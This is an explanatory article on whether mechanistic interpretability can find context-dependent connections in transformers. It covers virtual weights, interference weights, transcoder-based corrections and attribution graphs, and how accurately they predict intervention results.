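# Can Mechanistic Interpretability Detect Context-Dependent Connections Inside Large Models?

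## What is a context-dependent connection inside a language model?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain trained neural networks by working out the computation inside them. Today it mainly studies large language models, which predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as finer control.

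A connection inside a language model is the influence of one part of the network on a later part. It is context-dependent when its strength, sign or existence changes with the rest of the input. Training sets the network's parameters, called weights, which then stay the same for every input. The network also computes new values, called activations, from each input. A researcher with access to the model can read every weight and record every activation and still not know which parts influence which others, because many of those influences exist only on some inputs.

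### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3), each containing an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this design in terms that much later work has kept. In their account a layer never overwrites the vector at a token position. It reads from the vector and adds its own output. The running total is the residual stream:

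r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

Here a⁽ⁱ⁾ is the output of the attention block in layer i, and m⁽ⁱ⁾ is the output of the MLP. After the last layer, the model converts the total into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. A higher score makes that token more likely to come next. Because each component adds its output to the same sum, an early component has a direct connection to every later one. Multiplying the earlier component's output weights by the later component's input weights gives the fixed strength of that connection, which Elhage and colleagues named a virtual weight.

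The MLP works on one token position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, passes the sum through a nonlinear function and writes the result back. The simplest such function, ReLU, returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise.

Each layer of a language model has many attention heads, which carry information from one position to another. Each head's computation has two parts. The QK (query-key) circuit compares positions and produces the attention pattern, a set of weights A over the current and earlier tokens that sum to one. The OV (output-value) circuit is a fixed matrix that determines what the head copies from the tokens it attends to. The head's output at position i is the sum over positions j of Aᵢⱼ · W_O W_V xⱼ, where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and, a sentence later, breaks off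 after the word "Aunt". An induction head gives a large weight to "Sally" because the token just before it matches the current one, and its OV circuit copies "Sally" towards the output. On another text, the same head copies a different name without any change to its parameters.

### Features, circuits and tests

Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units for a map of connections. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in activation space. This depends on few concepts being active at the same time. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units that each represent one recognisable thing and are active on few inputs.

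The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of the large one. Given an activation vector x, it computes

f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

where g is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, W_enc and the two b terms are learned, and f is a long list of feature activations, nearly all zero. A second matrix rebuilds x from f. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt vector and the use of many features at once. An SAE describes a state of the model. A transcoder has a similar build but receives the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, so it stands in for a step of computation. At the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

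Researchers disagree about how much these dictionaries improve on plain neurons. Ameisen and colleagues found that their transcoder features beat neurons on every measure of reconstruction, sparsity and readability they compared. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested how well different units capture the variables that a task depends on, and found that SAE features did no better than the raw dimensions of the activations. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) needed only about 200 MLP neurons to reproduce almost all of Llama 3.1 8B's performance on subject-verb agreement. These results are compatible, since a small set of neurons can account for a behaviour without each neuron having a clear meaning, but they show that what counts as a "connection" always depends on the choice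 of units.

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. Researchers represent it as a graph whose nodes are heads, MLP layers, neurons or features, and whose edges are the influences between them. Arora and colleagues state that both nodes and edges may depend on the input.

Researchers test whether a component matters by changing it and observing the output. In activation patching, they replace its activation with the value it takes on another prompt. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of running a model on "the capital of France is" while inserting activations from the same sentence about Italy. If inserting one component's value moves the answer from Paris towards Rome, that component carries information about the country. The test cannot detect whatever the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city, so the choice of the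 second prompt limits which connections researchers can find.

For whole circuits the common score is faithfulness, the share of the model's task performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated, that is, replaced by uninformative values. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, write it as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

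G is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. The measure m is usually the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a wrong one. If m is 4 for the full model, −2 for the ablated model and 2.5 for the circuit, faithfulness is 4.5/6, or 0.75. A circuit scores 1 if it matches the full model and 0 if it matches the ablated model. It can score above 1 if it omits components that lower m, and it scores below 0 if it does worse than the ablated model.

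Mueller and colleagues warn that definitions vary from study to study. Some researchers want the components that help performance, while others want every component that affects it, for better or worse, and both groups call their score faithfulness. Researchers also average m over a whole dataset, so including or excluding an edge that matters on one prompt in a thousand barely changes the score.

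### Where the dependence on context comes from

Ameisen and colleagues divide the interaction between two features into a context-independent component and a context-dependent one. The virtual weight is part of the context-independent component. It is not a reliable measure of how features interact when the model runs, partly because of interference, meaning weights between features that never act together. The context-dependent component has four sources.

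A neuron or feature outputs zero until its summed input exceeds a threshold. Below the threshold, changing one input changes the sum but not the output. Whether a connection has any effect therefore depends on the other inputs at that moment.

The attention pattern makes connections between tokens depend on context. The OV matrix is constant, but the model multiplies it by an attention weight that it computes from the prompt. A weight near zero nearly removes the connection. Since the weights at each position must sum to one, adding a token that attracts strong attention weakens the connections from all the others, even though those tokens are unchanged.

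*Normalisation.* The model rescales the residual stream vector before each block reads it. RMSNorm, the common variant, divides each entry by the root mean square of all entries. If a feature writes the same amount on two prompts but the whole vector is twice as large on one of them, its contribution after rescaling is half as large on that prompt. Because the divisor is always positive, it changes the strength of a direct connection but never its sign when everything else is held fixed. It can still push a later unit above or below its threshold. Elhage and colleagues left normalisation out of their analysis for simplicity. Arora and colleagues hold the divisor, the attention weights and the gating factor inside each neuron at their values on the prompt under study, which makes the model linear for that prompt alone.

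A connection can depend on other components, because one part of a model can enable, mask or replace another. Elhage and colleagues saw signs that some attention heads and neurons erase what earlier layers wrote, and noted that some may do so only in certain cases. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the prompt names a well-known person. The suppressed features are inactive on a question about Michael Jordan, so a record of active features does not include them. The researchers found them by comparing such prompts with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

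Replacement causes the opposite problem. When an experimenter removes a component, a backup may take over its function (self-repair), which makes the original look unimportant. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats such arrangements as logic gates, including AND gates, which need both inputs, and OR gates, which need only one. It counts a circuit as complete only if the circuit and the full model give similar outputs no matter which components are removed from both. A circuit that includes only one of two interchangeable inputs therefore fails the test.

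Masking and enabling work through thresholds, attention and normalisation, so they are not additional mechanisms. They are worth treating separately because the cause lies in a component that the experimenter may not be examining.

### A connection with two inputs

The effect of a threshold is easy to calculate by hand for a target unit that computes ReLU(2a + 2b − 3), where a and b are earlier features, each either 0 (inactive) or 1 (active). Removing a means setting it to 0.

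| a | b | 2a + 2b − 3 | Output | Output after removing a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The weight from a to the target is 2 in every row, but removing a changes the output only in the last row, where b is also active. When b is off, removing a lowers the sum from −1 to −3, but the output does not change because both sums are below zero.

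Even in the last row, two reasonable measurements give different sizes for the connection. Multiplying the activation of a by its weight gives 2, which is the amount a adds to the sum inside the brackets. Removing a lowers the output by only 1, because the threshold prevents a further drop. Both measurements are valid, so a study has to specify which it reports.

Real models contain such units. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sum 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found, some features respond to a number ending in 6 being added to a number ending in 9, and promote an answer ending in 5. When they reversed the sign of the features for either number's final digit, these combined features became less active, as did the rest of the pathway for the last digit, while the pathway for the answer's rough size stayed mostly intact. With the features for the 6 reversed, the model answered 98 instead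 of 95.

They also explain why a model needs such intermediate units for addition. A unit that thresholds a sum of separate inputs cannot respond to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 without also responding to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The two correct pairs use the same four inputs as the two swapped pairs, so their combined totals are equal. If both correct pairs exceed the threshold, at least one swapped pair must exceed it too. The model therefore cannot build a general "equals 5" detector in one step and has to build it from units that each respond to a particular combination.

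### Tracing, stating the condition, and finding

Claims to have "found" a connection can refer to three different achievements, and the toy unit separates them.

Tracing a connection on a given prompt is the easiest case. The researcher starts with a prompt on which a and b are both active, removes a, and the output falls. This shows that the connection operated on that prompt.

Stating the condition under which the connection operates requires more evidence. Removing only a on that one prompt does not distinguish this unit from one that computes ReLU(a) and ignores b, because the output drops from 1 to 0 in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to identify b, vary it, and check that the resulting rule holds on prompts that were not used to form it.

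Finding the connection without knowing its trigger is harder still. If no test prompt activates b, removing a never changes the output, and a search that ranks connections by measured effect will discard this one. The weights still contain the answer, and with only three numbers, anyone can work out the last row of the table without running the model. But a model with 30 million features has roughly 450 trillion pairs, and a search would also have to consider which third feature might govern each pair.

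The phrase "at scale" needs specifying because it covers three quantities. The first transformers that Elhage and colleagues analyzed had at most two layers and no MLPs. Rai and colleagues study models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters, and Ameisen and colleagues study a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest dictionaries in the Ameisen study hold 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Haiku, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

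The studies remain smallest in the number of prompts they examine. Rai and colleagues use 600 prompts to discover the circuit for each variant of a task, and Ameisen and colleagues examine addition on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. If a trigger occurs on one prompt in a thousand, a random sample of 600 misses it about 55% of the time. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts.

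A method can be large on one of these measures and small on another. The graphs of Ameisen and colleagues draw on 30 million features, but each graph describes a single prompt. The circuits of Rai and colleagues average over hundreds of prompts, but their parts are whole attention heads and MLP layers.

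## How much can be read from the model's weights without choosing a prompt?

A map of connections read from the weights alone would hold for every input, because the weights don't change between inputs. A result from an experiment on one prompt may not hold for others. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. If patching on one text shows that this feature activates a later one, the experimenter still does not know whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the later feature sometimes stays inactive when a Polish surname appears. Testing more texts would reduce the uncertainty about both questions but not remove it. In principle, a complete list of the weights into the later feature would answer both.

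### The virtual weight between two features

Dunefsky and colleagues obtained such a list by splitting each connection into an input-dependent term and an input-independent term. Sparse autoencoders do not allow this split across an MLP. A feature before the MLP affects a feature after it through many neurons, each with its own threshold, so the effect changes with the input. A transcoder replaces the MLP, so the direct path from one transcoder feature to a later one runs only through the residual stream, where contributions add.

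The derivation is short. A target feature j computes its summed input as the inner product eⱼ · x, where x is the residual stream and eⱼ is the feature's encoder vector, the direction it reads from. A source feature i with activation aᵢ writes aᵢ times a decoder vector. In a cross-layer transcoder it has a separate decoder vector dᵢ(ℓ) for each layer ℓ it writes to, and only the layers from its own up to the one before the target's encoder count. Because the stream is a sum, the source contributes aᵢ · Vᵢⱼ to the target's input, where

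Vᵢⱼ = (Σ dᵢ(ℓ)) · eⱼ

is the virtual weight. If the source's two relevant decoder vectors are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), they sum to (1, 1, 3). With an encoder vector of (2, −1, 1) the virtual weight is 2 − 1 + 3 = 4, and a source active at 0.5 adds 2 to the target's input. Normalisation rescales that contribution from prompt to prompt, but V stays the same.

As with the two-input unit above, working out when the connection operates requires all the weights into the target and the target's threshold, not just one virtual weight.

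Dunefsky and colleagues tested this kind of reading in blind case studies on GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model. They picked features at random and tried to work out what each one responds to, using only the weights and the activations on prompts whose text was hidden. For feature 355 in the layer 8 transcoder, they traced which earlier features contributed to it on one hidden prompt. They then multiplied those features' encoder vectors by the model's token embeddings to see which tokens activate them. The contributing features responded to semicolons, years such as 1973, an opening bracket and surnames. The researchers guessed that feature 355 marks semicolons inside academic citations, and the examples that activated it most strongly confirmed this. They could interpret each contributing feature from the weights, but they used activations from a real prompt to find which features to interpret.

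Stronger evidence that the weights carry usable structure comes from GPT-2 Small, which completes prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. The largest fixed connections through one attention head into the features relevant to this task came from features that respond to two-digit numbers. Only 100 of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers, so this result is unlikely to be due to chance.

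### Why large weights can mean nothing

Every feature has a virtual weight to every later feature, but many of these weights are interference caused by superposition. In a residual stream with 256 dimensions, two random unit vectors typically have an inner product of about 0.06, but the largest inner product among 300 million random pairs is about 0.35. A search for the strongest connections in a large dictionary therefore returns some pairs of unrelated features.

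In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) produced interference weights in networks small enough that the useful connections were known. They trained a network to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and recover each one. The only useful connections run from each feature to itself, so every other weight is interference. When they trained a second copy from a different random start, only the useful weights agreed between the two copies. With 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated task, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so a simple size cut-off could not separate them. The note is informal, and Olah, Turner and Conerly ask readers to hold its claims with low confidence.

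A year later, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) provided evidence from a trained language model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They took a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and wrote out the roughly 331 million virtual weights between its tokens, positions, transcoder features and output logits. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to the output favours "utions" as the next token. That sequence never occurs in the training data, so whenever the weight has an effect, it makes the prediction worse. The weight exists because the tokens share 256 dimensions. If each virtual weight were a separate parameter, training would not be expected to produce it.

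In larger models, researchers can observe only whether two features are ever active together. Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features from their 18-layer research model and recorded which of their connections linked features that were active together somewhere in about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion linked features that were never active together in that sample. Ameisen and colleagues treat this as only suggestive of interference, because the sample may lack the tokens on which those connections matter.

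That reservation is important. In the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, 88 of 10 million features are active on an average token. If activity were spread evenly, each feature would be active on about one token in 114,000, and two unrelated features would be active on the same token roughly 0.01 times in 150 million tokens. Most pairs will therefore never be active together in a sample of that size, whether their connection is noise or matters only in a rare context.

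Whether researchers can leave interference weights out of the map also depends on what the map is for. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that these weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to make a model fail. An unusual input may activate two features that never occur together in ordinary text. Olah and colleagues think researchers studying a model's goals and reasoning can probably leave interference out, but they are not fully convinced and say the claim warrants serious scrutiny.

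### Correcting the weights with activation statistics

Ameisen and colleagues proposed two corrections that multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how the two features behave on real text. The expected residual attribution, or ERA, is the average contribution of the source over all tokens, counting only those where the target is active:

ERAᵢⱼ = E[1(aⱼ > 0) · aᵢ] · Vᵢⱼ

The term 1(aⱼ > 0) equals 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. Weak activations often respond to a mixture of things, so a second version gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active. This is the target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

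TWERAᵢⱼ = (E[aⱼ aᵢ] / E[aⱼ]) · Vᵢⱼ

The three pairs below illustrate the formulas on a made-up sample of 1,000 tokens. In each pair, the source is active on 10 tokens with a value of 3, and the target is active on 10 tokens with a value of 2.

| Connection | Virtual weight | Tokens with both active | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large weight, features never coincide | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small weight, features usually coincide | 0.2 | 9 | 0.0054 | 0.54 |
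| Inhibitory weight, source always silences target | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the small weight, E[aⱼ aᵢ] is 9 × 6 / 1,000, or 0.054, and E[aⱼ] is 0.02. Multiplying their ratio, 2.7, by the virtual weight of 0.2 gives a TWERA of 0.54. This connection ranks last by virtual weight but first by TWERA, which is the intended result if the large weight is interference.

The inhibitory connection shows the drawback. Suppose the target's other inputs add up to 5 whenever the source is active. The source contributes 3 × −4 = −12, so the total falls to −7 and the target outputs nothing. Without the source, the target would output 5. The connection changes the computation every time it operates, yet it scores exactly zero because it silences the target whenever the source is active, so the two are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that TWERA handles inhibition poorly and that any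 filter based on co-occurrence will miss such weights. This is a serious gap for a study of context-dependent connections, since one feature switching off another is among the clearest examples.

Turner and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating what the target would have done without the source. In the inhibitory pair, removing the source changes the target's output from 0 to 5. For the large weight, suppose the target's other inputs total −20 when the source is active. The source raises the sum only to −5, so the target's output is zero with or without it, and the calculated effect is correctly zero. The same calculation also distinguishes two connections that TWERA scores alike.

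However, it takes much more computation. With 88 features active on a token, counting co-occurrences involves fewer than 4,000 pairs. Checking each active source against every target it might be silencing involves up to 880 million pairs per token in a dictionary of 10 million features. Turner and colleagues worked with only 4,096 features, and they say their measures do not scale well to frontier models.

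The corrections helped noticeably on real features. Ameisen and colleagues examined a feature in the 18-layer model that promotes the names of games. Many of its largest virtual weights led to features with no clear relation to games. After they re-sorted the list by TWERA, many more of the top connections made sense, including one to a feature for the sport of ultimate frisbee that had also stood out in the raw list. But many extremely small virtual weights also received high TWERA values, so TWERA reorders the whole list by which features tend to occur together, as well as removing noise. A map corrected this way doesn't require choosing a prompt, but it does depend on the body of text chosen, and a connection whose trigger is absent from that text gets a score of zero.

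### Where a global map was readable

The other remedy Ameisen and colleagues describe is to study only the features active in a small domain. They kept the features active on at least 10 of their 10,000 addition prompts. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features were prominent on these problems. Those features form at most about 4 million source-target pairs, compared with about 50 trillion in the full dictionary.

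Most of the remaining connections were interpretable without correcting for co-occurrence. Features that detected one of the numbers fed features for pairs of final digits, such as 6 + 9, which in turn fed features that represented properties of the sum. A feature that promoted numbers ending in 5 received input from the features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, among others, so reading the weights revealed several routes to the same output at once. Almost no features represented the complete answer until the last layers.

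Addition is an unusually favourable case because two numbers define each prompt completely. The researchers could therefore plot a feature's activity on a 100-by-100 grid and see exactly when it responds. When they relied on ordinary text examples instead, they mislabelled several features, taking a detector for "6 plus 9" to be a detector for sums ending in 5. No such grid exists for features related to refusal or harmful requests. The researchers had some success with these, finding that in Claude 3.5 Haiku the general feature for harmful requests receives global inputs from features for many specific kinds of harm. But they mostly found global connections hard to understand.

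Attention is another reason, besides interference. The virtual weight covers only the direct path at a single token position, while the edges that matter on a prompt also include paths through attention heads. Researchers could compute a fixed weight through each head, but they would also need to know which token the head attends to and when. These single-head weights would still leave out paths that run through several heads.

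In the tiny model of Turner and colleagues, ignoring attention would give the wrong explanation of one feature, which is active mainly on line breaks in lists of code declarations. Its largest positive direct weights come from token positions, which would suggest that it responds to certain places in a text. But position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. Their sum never exceeds about 30% of what the feature needs to become active. The weights that matter most are negative ones from other whitespace tokens. Attention brings in similar evidence of surrounding code on both line breaks and other whitespace, and the negative direct weights keep the feature inactive on the other whitespace. The researchers needed the direct weights, the attention input and activation statistics to establish this conditional connection.

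### How small could the map become?

If most virtual weights are noise, deleting them might leave a list short enough to read. Turner and colleagues tested this by scoring each weight's effectiveness, an estimate of how much the model's output probabilities would change without it. For a weight w from a source with activation s to an output token with probability p, the score is

½ · w² · E[s² · p(1 − p)]

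The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the token is implausible, so the large weight from "IN" to "utions" scores about a thousand times lower than the highest-scoring weights from "IN". ERA and TWERA are proxies for this score that take less compute, and the researchers report that expected attribution gives quite similar values.

Deleting the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the model's prediction error, initially 3.38 nats, by only about 0.01 nats. (A nat is the unit of error when the calculation uses natural logarithms.) Deleting 85% raised it by 0.07 nats. Choosing which weights to delete by raw size instead raised the error far more at every level, so the raw virtual weight is a poor guide to importance even in a model this simple.

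The remaining map still has about 50 million connections (15% of 331 million), even though the model has only one layer and 2.9 million parameters. Turner and colleagues also sampled 7,765 weights and measured the helpfulness of each, meaning how much prediction error rises on average when they remove it. They found that 47.6% were helpful. They estimate that 2.43% of all the weights, about 8 million, would account for 90% of the total helpfulness, though the effects may not add up when many weights are removed at once. They conclude that a better scoring rule would gain little and that progress depends on finding different units in which the same computation needs fewer connections.

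### Keeping only the strongest weights

In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) used a more selective method, WeightLens. They assumed that a fixed connection is meaningful only if it is far stronger than the others, and that such outliers tend to hold across contexts. WeightLens describes a target feature by the tokens that activate it. It first collects tokens whose embeddings align unusually well with the target's encoder vector. It then finds earlier features whose virtual weights to the target are at least three standard deviations from the mean, and adds the tokens that describe those features. Finally, it runs each candidate token through the model on its own and keeps those that activate the target.

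WeightLens produced a validated description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. The share dropped in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, and in layer 12 of Gemma most features depended heavily on context. Standard methods describe a feature by summarising the texts that activate it most. In an automated evaluation of about 250 features per layer, the WeightLens descriptions matched or beat the standard ones on clarity and on how strongly features responded to the described concept. They did worse on purity, which measures whether a feature is active only on what its description covers. Golimblevskaia and colleagues take the lower purity to mean that many features also respond to contexts that the analysis of the weights did not identify.

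To check the assumption directly, they compare the weights with a graph of contributions on a single prompt, "The team completed all". They examine the inputs to a feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B that responds to forms of "all". Two of this feature's strongest fixed connections, from features in layers 16 and 18, also appear in the graph, alongside other connections that depend on the preceding words. The layer 18 feature contributes 8.03 to the layer 20 feature's input, slightly less than the 8.91 that comes directly from the embedding of "all".

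On that embedding path, however, the weights were misleading. The tokens with the strongest fixed connection to the target feature were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", but none of them activates it. The comparison covers one feature and its neighbours on one prompt, so it illustrates the assumption but does not show how often it holds. The researchers say they cannot guarantee that the two shared connections appear in every context containing "all".

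The validation step can discard connections that depend on context. A feature in layer 3 of Gemma responds to Python code that draws charts, and an earlier feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted" has a strong virtual weight to it. That connection looks sensible, but WeightLens discards it because the token "plots" on its own does not activate the chart-code feature. WeightLens keeps the token "receptor", which does activate the feature on its own. The resulting description therefore omits plotting code, which is what the feature mostly responds to. The words for plotting may affect the feature only when there is code around them. Golimblevskaia and colleagues state that they cannot tell whether the discarded connection is meaningful without examining real inputs.

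## What does an attribution graph show about one prompt?

A model's weights contain every connection that could operate. Ameisen and colleagues build an attribution graph to show which connections contributed to the answer on a single prompt. Its nodes include the features active on that prompt, and its edges measure how much each node contributed to later features and to the output. The graph describes only that prompt, but this restriction removes two of the obstacles to reading weights. Most interference disappears because features that never act together cannot both appear in the graph, and the researchers can record which positions each attention head attended to.

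### Building the graph

The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder to predict the output of every MLP layer. Each feature reads the residual stream through JumpReLU, a function that passes a value on unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. Training minimises the squared prediction error, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty:

λ · Σ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i, ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of its concatenated decoder vectors, and λ and c are constants. Since tanh levels off at 1, the penalty depends more on how many features are active than on how strongly they activate.

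They then substitute the transcoder for all the MLP layers to get a replacement model. With the 10-million-feature dictionary, the replacement model's most likely next token matched that of the original 18-layer research model on 50% of test prompts. The researchers excluded easy cases by keeping only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Errors accumulate because those in earlier layers change the inputs to features in later layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still gives a figure of about 50% for full replacement.

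The researchers build a local replacement model to match the original more closely on the prompt they are studying. They run the original model once on that prompt, record its attention patterns and normalisation divisors, and hold both fixed in the replacement. At every token position and layer, they also add an error term equal to the true MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction. All of the replacement's activations and logits then match the original's exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), another survey, attributes this exact match to the error terms, which absorb whatever the transcoder misses. The match is therefore not evidence that the features are correct.

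With attention and normalisation fixed, the effect of one feature on the input of a later one is linear. The edge from source s to target t is

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t), where w(s→t) = Σ dₛ(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ) eₜ

The sum covers the layers ℓ that the source writes to before the target reads. The vector dₛ(ℓ) is the source's decoder for layer ℓ, and eₜ is the target's encoder. The matrix J(ℓ) carries a vector from the source's token position at layer ℓ to the target's position and layer. It adds up all routes through the residual stream and the attention heads, and each step through a head multiplies by the head's OV matrix and attention weight.

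The activation aₛ depends on the prompt. So does w, because J contains the attention weights and normalisation divisors from that prompt. Only the decoders, encoders and OV matrices stay the same across prompts. Suppose a feature on an earlier token reaches its target through one head, and the decoder, OV matrix and encoder multiply to 5. With an activation of 2 and an attention weight of 0.4, the edge is 2 × 0.4 × 5 = 4. If the attention weight is 0.1 on another prompt, the edge is 1, even though the activation is still 2.

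The weights of all the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold is applied. One backward pass through the model gives the weight of every edge into a given target, so computation grows in proportion to the number of active features.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node to sum to 1. If A now stands for the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on each other node along all paths is

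B = A + A² + A³ + …

Pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. Influence is calculated from absolute values, which keeps inhibitory edges in the graph but means that influence doesn't predict effect. For example, if a feature receives +10 from one source and −9 from another, its net input is 1, but the two sources get influence shares of 53% and 47%.

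A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, and the researchers group nodes with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand. For a prompt asking for the acronym of an invented "National Digital Analytics Group", they merged three features that respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, because only its first letter matters for the acronym. None of the automatic methods they tried could produce all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce this manual work.

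The finished graph describes the replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers change a group's activation in the original model and measure the effect on later features and the output. Because a cross-layer feature writes to several layers, they choose a range of layers, fix the MLP outputs within it at the altered values, and let the later layers run normally. They call this constrained patching. They also keep attention patterns frozen during these tests.

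### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised that completion, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas.

The graph contains a path with an intermediate step. Features for Dallas promote features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" promote a group the researchers labelled "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" groups both promote "say Austin", which promotes the answer. The graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses the intermediate step, so both explanations can be true.

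The researchers fixed the feature labels and groups before running the interventions. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas and "say Austin" features became less active, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the "capital" features, "say a capital" and "say Austin" became less active, while Texas stayed largely the same. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model gave completions that were not capitals.

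The researchers then took the features for California from a parallel prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than the inhibition results, because damage to a model can easily remove an answer but is unlikely to produce the specific answer the hypothesis predicts. The swap also indicates that the later part of the path works for more than one state. Similar swaps worked with places other than US states, though some required injecting the new features more strongly.

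Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic. Suppose a graph has a path from feature A to B to C. B's input depends on A through fixed weights, and constrained patching holds everything between them in place, so inhibiting A lowers B almost by construction. The informative results are the effects on C and on the output. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's answer as their most important source of validation.

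The Dallas graph is also one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from that quarter.

### What freezing leaves out

An edge shows how much a source contributed, but not the conditions under which it would have contributed. For the unit ReLU(2a + 2b − 3) with both inputs active, the graph shows contributions of 2 and 2 and a bias of −3, but no edge shows that the unit would output 0 if it lost either input. A unit with a bias of −1 would have the same two edges, but would still output 1 after losing either input.

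A reader who knows the bias can work out the difference by subtracting one edge and checking whether the rest still exceeds the threshold. This gives part of the condition, but only for active inputs. A third feature that is inactive on this prompt has no node in the graph, even if it could replace a or block the target.

The subtraction also assumes that nothing else changes. In the original model, removing a feature can change where later heads attend, how much normalisation rescales the residual stream, and the part of the MLP output represented by the error terms. The local replacement model holds all three at their recorded values. Ameisen and colleagues compare this model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and becomes less accurate further away. In the graph for their acronym example, the word "National" had almost no influence on the answer "DAG". They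 suspect the word mainly affects attention patterns, which the edges do not explain.

### How well graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs more systematically on 20 prompts. They ablated every feature in each graph and measured the change in every downstream feature. The graph's influence scores and the measured changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs of features in the same order. Few pairs had high influence scores but no measured effect, or the reverse.

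The figure probably overstates the graphs' accuracy somewhat. Each ablation fixed the MLP outputs in the source's own layer and the next two, so direct effects on features that read within that range agreed with the graph automatically. The comparison also used absolute values, so it did not check whether the graph correctly distinguished excitation from inhibition.

A stricter test treats the local replacement model as a whole. The researchers applied the same perturbation to it and to the original model, then compared the resulting changes in activations. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. For the largest dictionary, the similarity ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8 across layers and kinds of perturbation. The errors compounded over later layers, where the direction of the change became gradually less accurate and its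 size could become badly wrong. The researchers suspect the frozen normalisation is responsible, since the original model can rescale a large disturbance and the replacement cannot. Both models ran with frozen attention, so the test does not measure the error that freezing attention introduces.

Larger dictionaries did not solve this. They reconstructed activations better but showed signs of slightly worse agreement under perturbation, with larger errors in size.

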